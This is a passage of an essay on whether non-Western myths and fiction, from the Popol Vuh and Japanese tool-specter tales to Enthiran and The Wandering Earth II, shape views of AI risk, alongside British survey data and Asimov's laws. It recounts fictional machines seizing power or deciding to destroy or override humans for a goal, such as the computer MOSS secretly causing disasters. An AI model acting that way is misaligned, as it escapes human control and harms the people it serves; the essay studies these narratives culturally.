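# How non-Western fiction and myth shape public and elite views of AI risk

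## What it would mean for stories to shape views of AI risk

People have told stories about artificial servants, guards and companions for close to three thousand years. Scholars use the term "AI narratives" for plots about intelligent machines that recur in fiction, journalism and government papers. Over the past decade, researchers from literary studies, anthropology, psychology and communication have asked whether these plots affect what people expect from artificial intelligence, including how much harm. "Harm" here covers machines escaping human control, misuse, lost jobs and dependence on foreign powers, which people often fail to distinguish.

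The best-known claim in this area is that Hollywood taught people in the West to fear robots, while people in Japan and some other places grew up with friendly fictional robots and learned to like them. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, made this case in Wired in *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* (2018). His Japanese example is Astro Boy, the robot hero of Osamu Tezuka's comics, though he concedes that the West has R2-D2. Oxford Political Review's *Robot Dialectics* (2019) repeated the contrast between Western robots that rebel and Japanese robots that are companions.

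Ito attributes the difference between Japanese and Western attitudes to robots to religion and history, not fiction. Shinto teaches that spirits exist in tools and rocks as well as in people, and he suspects that the West's history of industrial-scale slavery left the powerful afraid of being overthrown. On this account, Astro Boy reflects Japanese attitudes more than it causes them. If religion produced both the friendly robots in fiction and the friendly attitude to robots, showing Japanese children different cartoons would change that attitude very little.

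The claim is still repeated and still disputed. In *Japan Doesn't Love AI As Much As You Think It Does*, Allen (2026) argues that it is Orientalist, meaning that it explains Asian societies by a supposed exotic essence. He points out that AI is also popular with many Americans, and nobody explains this by Puritan theology. A newer version of the claim leaves out robots and holds that people in different regions fear different things about AI. According to *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026), Western worries center on jobs, privacy and superintelligence, while Middle Eastern ones often concern political stability and social order.

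If the claim is right, a warning that AI could escape human control will sound familiar in London and odd in Tokyo, whatever its merits. Familiarity can also make a warning easier to dismiss. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that the investor Marc Andreessen, in his 2023 manifesto for faster technological growth, dismisses cautious critics partly by linking their views to Frankenstein and the Terminator.

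Stories could also affect regulation. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report by the Royal Society (Britain's academy of sciences) and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, raises the concern that officials might act on a misleading story because they or the public believe it. Exaggerated hopes could leave an industry without the rules it needs, while exaggerated fears could lead to rules that stifle it or guard against something that never happens. The concern is plausible, but it came from four workshops with more than 150 experts, and the report does not claim to review the evidence systematically. However, some participants thought that fear of nuclear power had helped make the people who worked on it careful.

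A fear isn't mistaken just because it came from a film. The workshop organisers treated some popular fears as distractions partly because they thought human-like AI might be decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. That estimate now looks much less plausible.

### The plot that serves as a baseline

Comparisons between traditions nearly always use the uprising narrative as their baseline. In this narrative, people make a being that acquires a will of its own, escapes their control and turns on them. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the usual starting point, although its creature is biological. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", and its robots rebel against their masters and destroy them. *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels brought the plot to a mass audience. The Royal Society found that by 2018 many British news outlets routinely illustrated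 articles on AI safety with the Terminator.

*R.U.R.*, the play that gave the robot its name, is Czech. Whether Prague in 1920 counts as "Western" depends on how the term is defined, but the play came from outside the English-speaking world, whose stories supposedly taught everyone to fear robots.

According to the Royal Society, this plot may be common because studios finance films that resemble earlier hits, and because a story about a world where nothing goes wrong is hard to make interesting. A culture could produce many stories about killer robots for those reasons alone, so the plot's success doesn't necessarily mean that Western audiences were already frightened.

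### Eight hopes and fears

Uprising is only one of the plots in stories about AI. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified eight narratives, which form four pairs of a hope and a matching fear. The hope in each pair depends on people keeping control of the AI, and the fear is about losing it. In one pair, people hope AI weapons will give them power over others and fear the weapons will turn on them.

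Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal drew these narratives mainly from English-language works. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) describes the framework as one for "Anglophone Western" narratives and reports a survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. Respondents who had heard of AI read one sentence about each narrative and said whether they had come across the idea in the media or in conversation, and whether it excited or concerned them.

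| Narrative | What people hope for or fear | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | Much longer lives | 19% | 25% | 21% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | Losing one's identity | 13% | 8% | 38% |
| Ease (hope) | A life free of work | 53% | 29% | 13% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | Becoming redundant | 55% | 8% | 51% |
| Gratification (hope) | Having one's desires fulfilled | 16% | 11% | 30% |
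| Alienation (fear) | People no longer needing each other | 20% | 8% | 51% |
| Dominance (hope) | Power over others | 30% | 17% | 34% |
| Uprising (fear) | AI turning against people | 44% | 7% | 45% |

Even in Britain, fewer respondents were concerned about uprising, the fear that people associate with Hollywood, than about obsolescence or alienation. Dominance, which the scheme classifies as a hope, worried twice as many people as it excited, which makes sense given that the sentence respondents read was about smarter weapons.

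For the uprising item, respondents read that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. That is much milder than a revolt, and someone could have picked up the idea from a news story about chess. So the 44% probably overstates how many people had a robot rebellion in mind.

### Looking beyond English

From 2018 to 2022, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence ran a project called Global AI Narratives to find out how different cultures and regions perceive the risks and benefits of AI, and what influences those perceptions. The Leverhulme Trust, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and DeepMind Ethics & Society (now part of Google DeepMind) funded the project.

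Its main product is Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of 25 chapters. After two general chapters, the book is organized by region: Europe; the Americas and the Pacific; Africa, the Middle East and South Asia; and East Asia. Only one chapter is about Hollywood. Others cover Soviet robots, Satyajit Ray's fiction, Hawaiian ideas of data sovereignty and South Korean policy papers. The contributors interpret texts, films, artworks and official documents. They show what stories exist and what they might mean, but do not measure how the stories affect audiences. The idea that stories have effects was closer to a premise of the research than a finding. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence states on its page for the earlier, English-language project that the way people talk about new technologies can significantly influence their development, regulation and place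 in public opinion.

The collection includes policy papers as well as novels because many of the contributors' materials are what scholars call sociotechnical imaginaries. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009 for the way a nation's picture of its future steers its science and technology. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles that use the idea, traces how it widened. By 2015 Jasanoff was defining imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", and she allowed that companies, professions and social movements could have them as well as nations. Here the term also covers feared futures, which work in much the same way.

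The important words in the definition are "institutionally stabilised". Unlike a film, which comes and goes, an imaginary has ministries, budgets and strategy documents behind it. This makes it more likely to matter but also harder to study, because anyone who finds that a population shares its government's picture of AI can't easily tell whether that picture came from novels or from the ministry. Oldenburg and Papyshev's study has a related limit. They compare three camps in the debate over AI risk through one manifesto-style text each, and conclude that such visions could narrow the options that policymakers consider. A close reading of three texts can make that effect plausible, but it can't show that it happened.

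### The trouble with "non-Western"

"Non-Western" is a convenient label for traditions from outside Europe and the English-speaking settler countries, or indigenous to those countries. It separates Brazil from Portugal and groups China, the Gulf states and Nigeria together, although *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* describes quite different concerns in China, the Middle East and Africa. Specialists still use the contrast. *Artificial intelligence*, Cearns's (2026) encyclopedia entry on the anthropology of AI, sets "Eurocentric perspectives" against "non-Western worldviews" and covers Confucianism, Daoism and a Buddhist ritual in Japan in one paragraph.

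One problem is that traditions borrow from each other. According to the Royal Society's history, the skills of automaton-making survived mainly in the Byzantine and Islamic worlds for several centuries, so western Europeans came to regard mechanical marvels as foreign and slightly suspect. Borrowing has since gone in every direction. In *The Apocalypse Before Dinner*, Micozzi (2026) remembers the Japanese cartoon *Atlas UFO Robot* arriving on Italian public television on 4 April 1978, when he was nine. He and his brother soon had the shirts. A survey would classify Micozzi as a Westerner, even though the robot of his childhood was Japanese.

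The other problem is that every tradition contains conflicting stories. In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has intelligent and perfectly loyal attendants made of gold, so the oldest known Western story of something like AI is about good servants. The chapter on Soviet science fiction in *Imagining AI* takes the evil robot and the funny robot as its two main types. In *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, an interview for The Good Robot, Cave says that mythologies in general contradict themselves. Greek myth, he says, has no single view of heroism or of life after death, and stories about AI are also inconsistent. Choosing examples selectively can therefore make a culture seem to love machines or to dread them.

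### From a story to a decision

Suppose that a story does change how a country deals with AI. Four things have to be true along the way:

1. **Recognition.** People know the story.
2. **Association.** It changes what comes to mind when they think of AI.
3. **Attitude.** Those associations change how much harm they expect, or which harm.
4. **Decision.** The attitude changes a policy preference, or something that an official, an engineer or an executive does.

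Effects tend to shrink along a chain like this. In the simplest model, the total effect is the product of the effects at each step. For example, if each of three steps passed on 30% of the change before it (an invented figure), less than 3% of the original change would reach the decision (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027), so even a very famous story may have no visible effect on policy.

Recognition is the easiest part to check, but writers on this subject often skip it. Researchers can check it with audience figures or a survey of which stories people know. A tale in a classical text that only scholars read can't do much to public opinion directly. To compare countries, researchers have to give people in each one the same list of titles, because the argument depends on audiences knowing different stories. If Japanese viewers have also seen *The Terminator*, the contrast starts to weaken.

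Researchers can study what people associate with AI by asking open questions and seeing what they volunteer. In the British survey, 622 people explained how they would describe AI to a friend. A quarter mentioned robots, and 36 wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 mentioned fiction, which Cave and colleagues considered too few to draw conclusions from. Fiction may still have influenced other answers, since people can remember an image from a film after forgetting its title. But the image may equally have come from a newspaper that put a picture of the Terminator above an article on AI safety. To separate the two influences, researchers have to show the story to some people and not to others, then compare what comes to mind.

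Most of the rival explanations concern the step from association to attitude. People choose what they watch, and those who already worry about technology may seek out dystopias. Events can also change how people see old films. *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026) suggests that decades of killer-AI cinema now feel more real than ever. If so, the news is making the films more persuasive. Random assignment deals with both problems within an experiment, but a ten-minute clip is a poor substitute for years of watching cartoons as a child. Researchers comparing countries can't randomly assign people to them, so they have to measure income, trust in institutions and experience with AI, and check whether stories explain anything that those factors don't. They also need to specify which risk they mean, since someone who is relaxed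 about robots may still be terrified of unemployment.

Stories could also shape which policies people support. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2021 study in which framing AI as technological progress increased support for related policies, while stressing its risks reduced support. This is evidence that framing can change policy views, but it comes from the review's discussion of news media, and agreeing with a policy in a questionnaire is not the same as making one. Fear of AI also does not imply support for any particular policy. Someone who fears an uprising may want research to stop, while someone who fears a rival state's dominance may want their own government to build AI faster. Researchers therefore have to ask about the policy itself, as one survey in four countries did for the regulation of AI weapons.

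Questionnaires are less useful for officials and engineers, so the evidence has to come from records of particular decisions. Dihal, in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, mentions a 100-page US Navy report that refers to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the rules that govern the robots in his fiction. She finds this slightly terrifying, because Asimov devised the Laws as a storytelling device, and if they worked perfectly there would be no story. The reference shows that someone involved in the report knew Asimov's work, but to show that he influenced the Navy, a historian would need drafts, minutes or interviews in which the Laws changed a decision.

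## Why made things rebel: stories from the Americas, Japan, India and China

Some histories of the uprising narrative begin in Greece, long before *Frankenstein*. Schmer-Galunder's *Culture in the Code* (2026) traces the idea that artificial beings will either serve their creators or turn on them, from Pandora and the bronze giant Talos to *R.U.R.*, HAL 9000 and the Terminator. She thinks mid-twentieth-century science fiction in English probably did the most to shape the version Silicon Valley tells about itself.

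That lineage is real, but other parts of the world have their own stories of made things rebelling. Grindstones attack their owners in a Maya book, and discarded tools eat people in a Japanese scroll. One such story shows that people could think of the plot without help from Europe, but not how common the plot was. The stories can also be compared with the Western versions by what causes the revolt and how it ends.

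### Tools with a grievance

The *Popol Vuh* is the sacred book of the K'iche' Maya of highland Guatemala. K'iche' authors wrote it down in the Latin alphabet in the sixteenth century, after the Spanish conquest. It survives in a copy the friar Francisco Ximénez made in the early eighteenth century. In its first part, the gods try to make beings who will remember and provide for them. The animals can't speak properly and a body of mud falls apart, so the gods carve people out of wood.

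The wooden people look human, talk and have children, but they have no hearts or minds and forget who made them. The god Heart of Sky sends a flood to destroy them. While a black rain falls, their animals and belongings attack them too. The dogs and turkeys say they will eat the people who ate them. The grindstones, which have had maize scraped across their faces every day, say they will grind their owners' flesh. The pots and griddles, sooty from years on the fire, want to burn their owners, and the hearthstones fly out of the fire at the people's heads. The wooden people climb onto their houses, which collapse, and run to caves, which close. Their only descendants are the spider monkeys.

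The tools and animals attack their owners for mistreating them, and each does to its owners what they did to it. The dogs complain in the most detail, saying that their owners never fed them and kept a stick ready at mealtimes. The gods start the catastrophe, having already condemned the wooden people for failing to understand and remember, and the revolt is part of the punishment. The rebels win, and the gods later succeed in making people from maize.

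The Sociable, a technology news site, has drawn a lesson from this for people trying to build superintelligence. It compares the created people to AI and the gods to researchers, and leaves out the pots. The analogy is natural, since the wooden people are a product that disappoints its makers. But the article says the gods destroyed humans who had grown too knowledgeable, whereas in the myth the wooden people die because they understand too little. The gods do act against the maize people for seeing too much, but only by clouding their eyes.

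The Japanese story involves a similar grievance but ends very differently. In *Tsukumogami ki (The Record of Tool Specters)*, Reider (2009) translates a tale from the Muromachi period (1336–1573) about *tsukumogami*, household objects that come to life. In the tale, tools receive souls after a hundred years and begin to trick people. To prevent this, households throw their old tools into the alleys before each New Year, while the tools are still a year short of a hundred.

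In a Japanese tale set in the 960s, the discarded tools of Kyoto hold a meeting one winter. After years of faithful service, they have been thrown into the street, where oxen and horses kick them. A Buddhist rosary called Ichiren advises them to answer hostility with kindness, and a club beats him nearly to death for it. A professor of Chinese literature, shown in the pictures as a scroll, explains that they can become specters by giving themselves up to the god of creation on the lunar New Year's Eve, when yin and yang change places. They do this and turn into men, women, demons, foxes and wolves. They settle in the hills, close enough to the capital to get food there. They eat people and cattle, build a castle out of flesh, and hold parties at which they compose poetry about cherry blossom.

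Unlike the revolt in the *Popol Vuh*, this one has an ironic cause. People throw the tools out to keep them from becoming specters, which makes the tools angry enough to become specters.

The tool specters are parading in honor of their god when they run into the Prince Regent, whose amulet bursts into flame and scatters them. The emperor orders Buddhist rites, and a troop of armed divine boys flies to the specters' den and defeats them. The boys offer to spare any who give up violence and embrace Buddhism. The specters accept and go to find Ichiren, who forgives them all, including the club. They train under him as monks of the Shingon school of esoteric Buddhism, and eventually they all become buddhas.

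In *Animating Objects*, the study that accompanies the translation, Reider (2009) argues that whoever wrote the tale mainly wanted to spread Shingon doctrine. Several Japanese schools taught that plants could reach enlightenment. The narrator claims that only Shingon teaches how plants and other things without senses can reach it through their own desire and practice, and a pot that becomes a buddha is a memorable way to promote that claim. The tale also puns on the tools being literal vessels, which can therefore hold a great deal of teaching. The moral at the end is that readers should leave the other schools for Shingon, not that they should look after old objects.

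Both grievances also appear in the Western classics. Frankenstein's creature turns violent after its maker abandons it and everyone it approaches drives it away. The robots in *R.U.R.* are cheap labor. They revolt after a woman who pities them prompts a scientist at the factory to make them more like people. Joi Ito suspected that the Western fear of robots had something to do with industrial-scale slavery. K'iche' storytellers had no such history, but they still imagined everything that served them, living or not, demanding retribution.

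The two older stories do lack an inventor. Schmer-Galunder's lineage depends on the premise that humans can create a mind, but no human in either story sets out to make a thinking object. In K'iche' religion, every object already has a spirit essence. In the Japanese tale, age and a god give tools their souls. Its narrator says that scholars of rival schools explain the agency of old tools as possession by gods or demons. He replies that tools share in the nature of the universe as much as living beings do, so they don't need to be possessed.

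So these stories aren't warnings about building something too clever. In Japan, the dangerous object has already been in the house for ninety-nine years. Later artists also made the objects look old. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century pictures of tool specters often show objects and clothes more familiar to medieval viewers than to the artists' own public, according to the University of Oregon's *Night parade of a hundred demons*.

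### A revolt without a motive

The Andean versions are harder to interpret because the oldest are pictures with no text. The Moche, who lived in the river valleys of Peru's north coast, decorated pots and temple walls with paintings of weapons, clothes and weaving tools that have arms and legs. *The Moche Revolt of the Objects* (Quilter 2017, first printed in 1990) connects these scenes with a myth found in many parts of the Americas, in which the sun dies and objects rise against people.

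Some of the scenes are violent. Dumbarton Oaks' *Narrative Themes* describes paintings in which clubs, maces and slingshots have grown human heads and limbs and are attacking their owners, while a priestess and an owl god appear to preside. A bottle in the Museo Larco in Lima shows a calmer scene, with the owl god beside a moon goddess. Below them, eleven warriors walk along threads that unwind from two skeins with snakes' heads. A priestess works the threads, surrounded by weaving tools in human form.

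*The Internet of Things Is Coming for Us* (2017), a New York Times essay by the archaeologist Castillo Butters and the journalist William Neuman, describes pictures of objects that come to life, some helpful and some hostile. In one scene, bowls of food walk up to the guests at a ceremony and jugs bend over to pour. In others, the objects defeat human warriors and parade them naked as captives. Castillo Butters, who helped excavate the tomb of a Moche priestess in 1991, thinks the pictures may express a deep uncertainty about the things people make. He adds that some researchers see nothing sinister in them.

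His essay also makes the most explicit comparison between any of these old stories and modern machines. In autumn 2016, hackers took over as many as 100,000 household devices by guessing their factory-set passwords. They used the devices to flood Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, knocking out Twitter and Netflix for many users. Castillo Butters likens this to the Moche world, where jugs and clothes might turn on their owners.

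The comparison, though, is with misuse of machines, not with machines that escape control. The hijacked devices had no aims and were controlled by the wrong people. The Moche objects could fit either case, since Castillo Butters suggests that they might turn on their makers by their own choice or through somebody else's black arts. The pictures alone can't settle which, and the Japanese narrator argued over a similar question.

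A written version comes from a Quechua manuscript that an unknown author wrote in Huarochirí, in the highlands of central Peru, in the first years of the seventeenth century. According to *Los dioses del manuscrito de Huarochirí*, the priest Francisco de Ávila encouraged or ordered the work. In the manuscript, the sun dies and darkness lasts for five days. Rocks bang together, mortars and grinding stones begin to eat people, and llamas drive humans about.

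Ávila retold the episode in Spanish in *Narrative of the errors, false gods, and other superstitions and diabolical rites*. He wonders whether the darkness was the eclipse at the death of Christ, then notices that it would have been night in Peru at the time. He dismisses the rest as lies because people without watches couldn't have counted five days with no sun. He was a missionary refuting his parishioners, so he was not a neutral witness. But his summary agrees with the manuscript on the main events, and neither explains why the mortars act as they do.

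In this story, the sun disappears, and with it the arrangement by which people use things and herd animals. The mortars revolt although nobody has mistreated them. Dumbarton Oaks connects the Moche scenes with *pachacuti*, a Quechua word for an upheaval of the social order or of the world. On that reading, the revolt is a symptom of the general disorder, and treating the tools better would not have prevented it.

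How the revolt ends depends on how much of a story one reads into the pictures. In Quilter's reconstruction, the owl and the woman lead the forces of night against the sun, and a god surrounded by rays defeats them and restores order. He suggests that another common Moche scene, in which attendants bleed prisoners and hand a goblet to the rayed god, may come next. He also thinks late Moche artists stressed the fighting because their society was in crisis. The archaeologist Patricia Lyon had already objected, in 1981 and 1987, that the details of the art don't match those of the myth. Quilter answers that the basic ideas do, which is probably true but is a much looser test. Quilter dates the Moche's flourishing to about AD 300 to 800, so the manuscript used to explain the pots is some eight centuries later than the last of them.

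### The demon who tested his gift

The Indian story of Bhasmasura involves no tools or machines, but it belongs here because the danger comes from a power that someone hands over without conditions.

Bhasmasura is an *asura*, one of the powerful beings who contend with the gods in Hindu myth. Through long and painful devotion, he persuades the god Shiva to grant him the power to turn anyone to ash by touching their head. Bhasmasura then decides to try the power on Shiva, in some versions because he wants Shiva's wife Parvati. Shiva can't withdraw the gift, so he runs. The god Vishnu rescues him by appearing as Mohini, a beautiful woman, who promises to marry Bhasmasura if he can match her dancing. He copies her moves until she puts a hand on her head, and when he does the same, he burns to ash.

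In an older version, from the Sanskrit scripture *Bhagavata Purana*, the demon is named Vrika and there is no dance. Vishnu appears as a young student, tells the demon that Shiva's promises are now worthless, and invites him to test this by touching his own head.

Unlike the grindstones, Bhasmasura has no complaint, since Shiva has treated him generously. Shiva's mistake is to grant a power that can be used against Shiva himself and that he cannot take back. Vishnu ends the threat by tricking Bhasmasura into using the power on himself, rather than by overpowering him or persuading him to reform, so the rescue depends on someone cleverer than the demon.

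### Robots in Tokyo, Chennai and Beijing

Stories with an inventor reached Asian audiences early. A Japanese translation of *R.U.R.* came out in 1923, and the Tsukiji Little Theater in Tokyo staged the play in July 1924, little more than a year after its London opening. The Japanese title, *Jinzō ningen* ("artificial human"), became a common term for robots. Theatergoers in Tokyo and London encountered the uprising narrative at nearly the same time, so it is hard to explain Japanese attitudes by the absence of that narrative.

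Nishimura Makoto, a biologist who had gone to work for a newspaper in Osaka, admired machines but objected to the idea of artificial people as slaves, which he found in Karel Čapek's play R.U.R. In 1928 he exhibited a large golden figure called Gakutensoku, "learning from the laws of nature", which could move its head, change its expression and write. By design, it did no useful work. Like Čapek, whose play ends with nearly everyone dead, Nishimura thought it would be bad to create a race of mechanical slaves. He responded by building a different kind of artificial person.

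The Tamil film *Enthiran* ("Robot", 2010), directed by S. Shankar, gives several causes for its robot's revolt and has a court choose between them. A scientist named Vaseegaran builds Chitti, a robot with his own face, for the Indian army. Rajinikanth plays both roles. Because Chitti obeys anyone, Vaseegaran's jealous former teacher, Bohra, can show an evaluation panel that Chitti will raise a knife to his own maker. Vaseegaran responds by giving Chitti emotions. Chitti then falls in love with Vaseegaran's fiancée, Sana, and deliberately ruins his demonstration for the army. Vaseegaran is furious, chops him up and has the pieces thrown away.

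Up to this point, Chitti's story resembles that of the discarded tools in Kyoto. Then Bohra, who wants robots to sell to terrorists, recovers the parts and installs a red chip that makes Chitti destructive. Chitti abducts Sana, builds an army of copies of himself and kills Bohra. Vaseegaran gets control of him and removes the chip. At the trial, Chitti plays a recording of Bohra installing it, which clears Vaseegaran. The court still orders Vaseegaran to dismantle the robot, and Chitti takes himself apart while saying goodbye. In an epilogue set in a museum, a child asks why Chitti had to be dismantled, and the robot's head replies that he had started to think.

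The verdict and the epilogue suggest different lessons. If a criminal's chip caused the violence, removing it should have been enough. The chip is gone by the time of the trial, but the court still has Chitti dismantled, and he seems to find this reasonable. The film gives viewers grounds to believe either that robots are safe in good hands or that a thinking robot is too dangerous to keep.

The sequel, *2.0* (2018), brings Chitti back as the rescuer. Mobile phones fly out of people's hands all over Chennai, form a swarm and start killing people in the telephone business. The ghost of Pakshi Rajan controls the phones, which have no will of their own, so the attack only looks like a revolt of objects. He was a bird expert who killed himself because he believed that phone signals were wiping out birds. Vaseegaran rebuilds Chitti to fight him, and Chitti wins with the help of the same red chip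 that made him a killer in the first film. Afterwards Vaseegaran admits that Pakshi Rajan had a point about phones.

In the Chinese film *The Wandering Earth II* (2023), directed by Frant Gwo, a computer turns on people because of the goal it is pursuing. The sun is about to destroy the Earth, and governments are building giant engines to push the planet to another star. A quantum computer called the 550W helps to run the project, and for nearly three hours it seems to be useful equipment. In a scene during the credits, it says it prefers the name MOSS, which is 550W upside down, and that it caused a series of disasters, including some shown in the film. It has calculated that destroying humanity is the best way to preserve human civilization.

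MOSS is pursuing something close to the purpose people gave it, by means that would kill them. It has no grievance, and no villain has tampered with it. The film does not end with its defeat. In *The Wandering Earth* (2019), which is set later, MOSS prepares to abandon the planet and save a space station carrying human embryos, and an astronaut stops it by setting the computer on fire.

In these modern works, unlike in the old myths, human beings build a mind. But the modern works are much weaker evidence that the plot arose independently. The old myths were not influenced by Hollywood, whereas Shankar and Gwo made their films for audiences who had known the Terminator for decades, and *R.U.R.* was an import to Tokyo. Cave and Dihal's collection studies such encounters between local stories and mainstream Western ones.

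### The same causes on both sides

Sorted by cause, the stories line up with well-known European and American ones:

| What sets off the revolt | Stories from the Americas and Asia | A European or American counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect or ill-treatment | *Popol Vuh*; *Tsukumogami ki* | *Frankenstein*; *R.U.R.* |
| A power given without limits | Bhasmasura | Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), in which an enchanted broom won't stop fetching water |
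| Corruption by a bad human | *Enthiran* | *Metropolis* (1927), in which an inventor uses a robot to start a riot |
| A goal pursued against human interests | *The Wandering Earth II* | *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which a defense computer seizes power to prevent war |
| The world is out of order | The Huarochirí manuscript | *Maximum Overdrive* (1986), in which machines attack people while the Earth passes through a comet's tail |

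The rows are rough categories, since *Enthiran* fits the first as well as the third, and the broom is only obeying orders. Still, it is hard to find a cause here that appears only in Western stories or only in non-Western ones. *Frankenstein* and MOSS are both counterexamples to the claim that Western stories blame the machine while others blame the owner.

Endings vary more, but they don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western either. The rebels win outright in the *Popol Vuh* and in *R.U.R.*, which closes with two robots in love, ready to replace the human race. Only the Japanese ending, in which the murderers repent, study and become buddhas, has no obvious Western match. Hollywood's nearest equivalent may be the second Terminator film, whose hero is the same model of machine as the killer in the first, but he changes sides because someone reprogrammed him rather than because he repents.

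### Who still knows the old stories

The evidence that modern audiences know these myths is uneven.

The tool specters have the best-documented history in these sources. The court noble Sanjōnishi Sanetaka wrote in his diary in 1485 that he had seen a set of the scrolls at the imperial palace. One sixteenth-century version survives in a temple in Gifu, and several copies survive from the Edo period (1603–1868). Reider also describes how a recent boom in monsters in Japanese popular culture has revived interest in the tool specters.

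But the specters changed over time. In eighteenth-century comic books, as Reider reports from another scholar's work, they are often little helpers with no grudge against anyone, so different from the medieval avengers that the old name may not suit them. Belief in them also seems to have faded. Engelsberg Ideas' *Japan's time of spirits* says that people appear to have taken the idea quite literally at first, and that some owners carried old objects to a shrine as a precaution. So a Japanese reader today may well know stories of old umbrellas coming to life without knowing that the specters in older stories ate people. That would be a reason to expect Japanese audiences to be relaxed about living objects, although it doesn't show that they are.

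People can also attach explanations to pictures long after they were made. *Man-Made Objects as Demons* discusses a famous scroll of object-demons and the story that the painter Mitsunobu copied them from the mold on the walls of a haunted temple. Someone probably invented that story decades or centuries after the scroll was painted, and no one knows what the picture originally meant. Modern viewers who see a robot in an old picture of a club with legs may likewise be adding a later meaning.

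There is good early evidence for the Maya revolt outside the *Popol Vuh*. In the sixteenth century, the Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas recorded a belief that the world would end a second time, by fire, and that grindstones and pots would then turn against the people they served. The revolt was therefore a prophecy as well as a memory, and his account suggests that it was not just one scribe's invention. Smarthistory notes that many characters from the book also appear on ancient Maya vessels, but this is evidence only for the age of the characters, not of the revolt. People in Santiago Atitlán still take apart a wooden figure called Maximón at Easter, which may echo the destruction of the wooden people, though this link is conjecture.

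Of the stories in this section, the Andean revolt has the weakest evidence of a living audience. Quilter argues from similarities between versions that the myth is very ancient and was shared across the Americas, but his case includes no chain of retellings linking the Moche to Huarochirí, or Huarochirí to the present. Modern readers tend to encounter the myth the way the narrator of *An Uneasy Alliance*, published in Kill Your Darlings, did. As an undergraduate, she briefly thought she had discovered the likeness between the mural and the myth, then found in the library that others had noticed it first.

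Bhasmasura's story, by contrast, is still very well known. Dancers perform his duel with Mohini in several regional traditions, and Dadasaheb Phalke, who made India's first full-length feature film, chose the story for his second, *Mohini Bhasmasur*, in 1913. In several Indian languages, his name is an ordinary expression for someone who uses the power he was given to destroy his benefactor or himself, and politicians and editorial writers still use it.

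## Obedient machines and the limits of obedience

In the stories of revolt, trouble begins when tools stop serving their owners. Storytellers have long known that an obedient servant can cause trouble too. Their stories differ in whom the machine obeys, whether its obedience does good or harm, and whether it may refuse.

The best-known rules on the subject are Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics:

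1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, as long as this doesn't conflict with the other two laws.

Asimov first set out all three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround" (1942). According to the *Laws of Robotics* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, he credited them to his editor, John W. Campbell, who thought they were already implicit in Asimov's earlier stories.

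Under these laws, a robot must obey any human's order and may refuse only to keep a human from harm, not because the work is degrading. Kerr, in *Minding the Machines*, points out that the laws are about robots rather than for them. They constrain the people who build the machines, so that the machines stay in what he calls "friendly servitude".

The laws seem to guarantee human control, as Clarke notes, but they cause many difficulties in Asimov's own stories. In "Runaround", the makers of an expensive robot have strengthened its Third Law to protect it. When someone casually orders it to fetch something from a dangerous place, the order and the danger balance out, and the robot runs in circles. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), vast computers do small harms to individuals for the good of humanity. Asimov later turned that principle into a "Zeroth Law", which outranks the other three.

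The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) follow an even simpler rule, as Science's *Robot Ethics* recounts: they must serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They do this so thoroughly that people end up living in a totalitarian society. So by 1947, American readers could find perfect service frightening without the influence of any other tradition.

### The performer who winked

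One of the oldest stories about a humanlike machine is in the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic that probably took its present form around AD 300 but includes older material. Giles (1912) translated parts of the book into English in *Taoist Teachings*.

King Mu of Zhou is returning from a journey to the west when a craftsman named Yan Shi presents him with a performer. It sings in tune when Yan Shi touches its chin and dances in time when he takes its hand. The king, watching with his concubines, thinks it is a real man. Near the end of the show it winks at the women, and the king wants to execute Yan Shi immediately.

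Yan Shi, terrified, pulls the performer apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The king inspects the organs and finds that they all work. Without its heart the figure can't speak, without its liver it can't see, and without its kidneys it can't walk. He is delighted, wonders aloud whether human skill can equal nature's, and takes the machine home with him.

The performer follows its maker's touch, and nobody in the story asks whether it could refuse. Its wink at the king's women is the only thing it does without a visible command. The king blames Yan Shi for the wink, but he still believes the performer is an insolent human actor. Yan Shi saves his own life by dismantling the figure, which proves that no man flirted with the women. This doesn't explain the wink, and the king is too impressed by the workmanship to ask about it.

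In the *Liezi*, the episode is mostly a story about skill, though it can easily be read as an early safety failure. It ends with two famous engineers, one proud of his siege ladder and the other of his wooden kite, who hear about Yan Shi and never dare to boast again. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction records that a modern Chinese writer, Tong Enzheng, proposed an extra law of robotics that forbids robots to fall in love. Such a law might have prevented the incident that frightened Yan Shi.

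### Orders that outlast the person who gave them

The *Lokapaññatti*, a Pali Buddhist text from Burma, contains a legend about machines that guard the Buddha's relics. The historian Adrienne Mayor retells it in *Robots guarded Buddha's relics in a legend of ancient India*, published in The Conversation.

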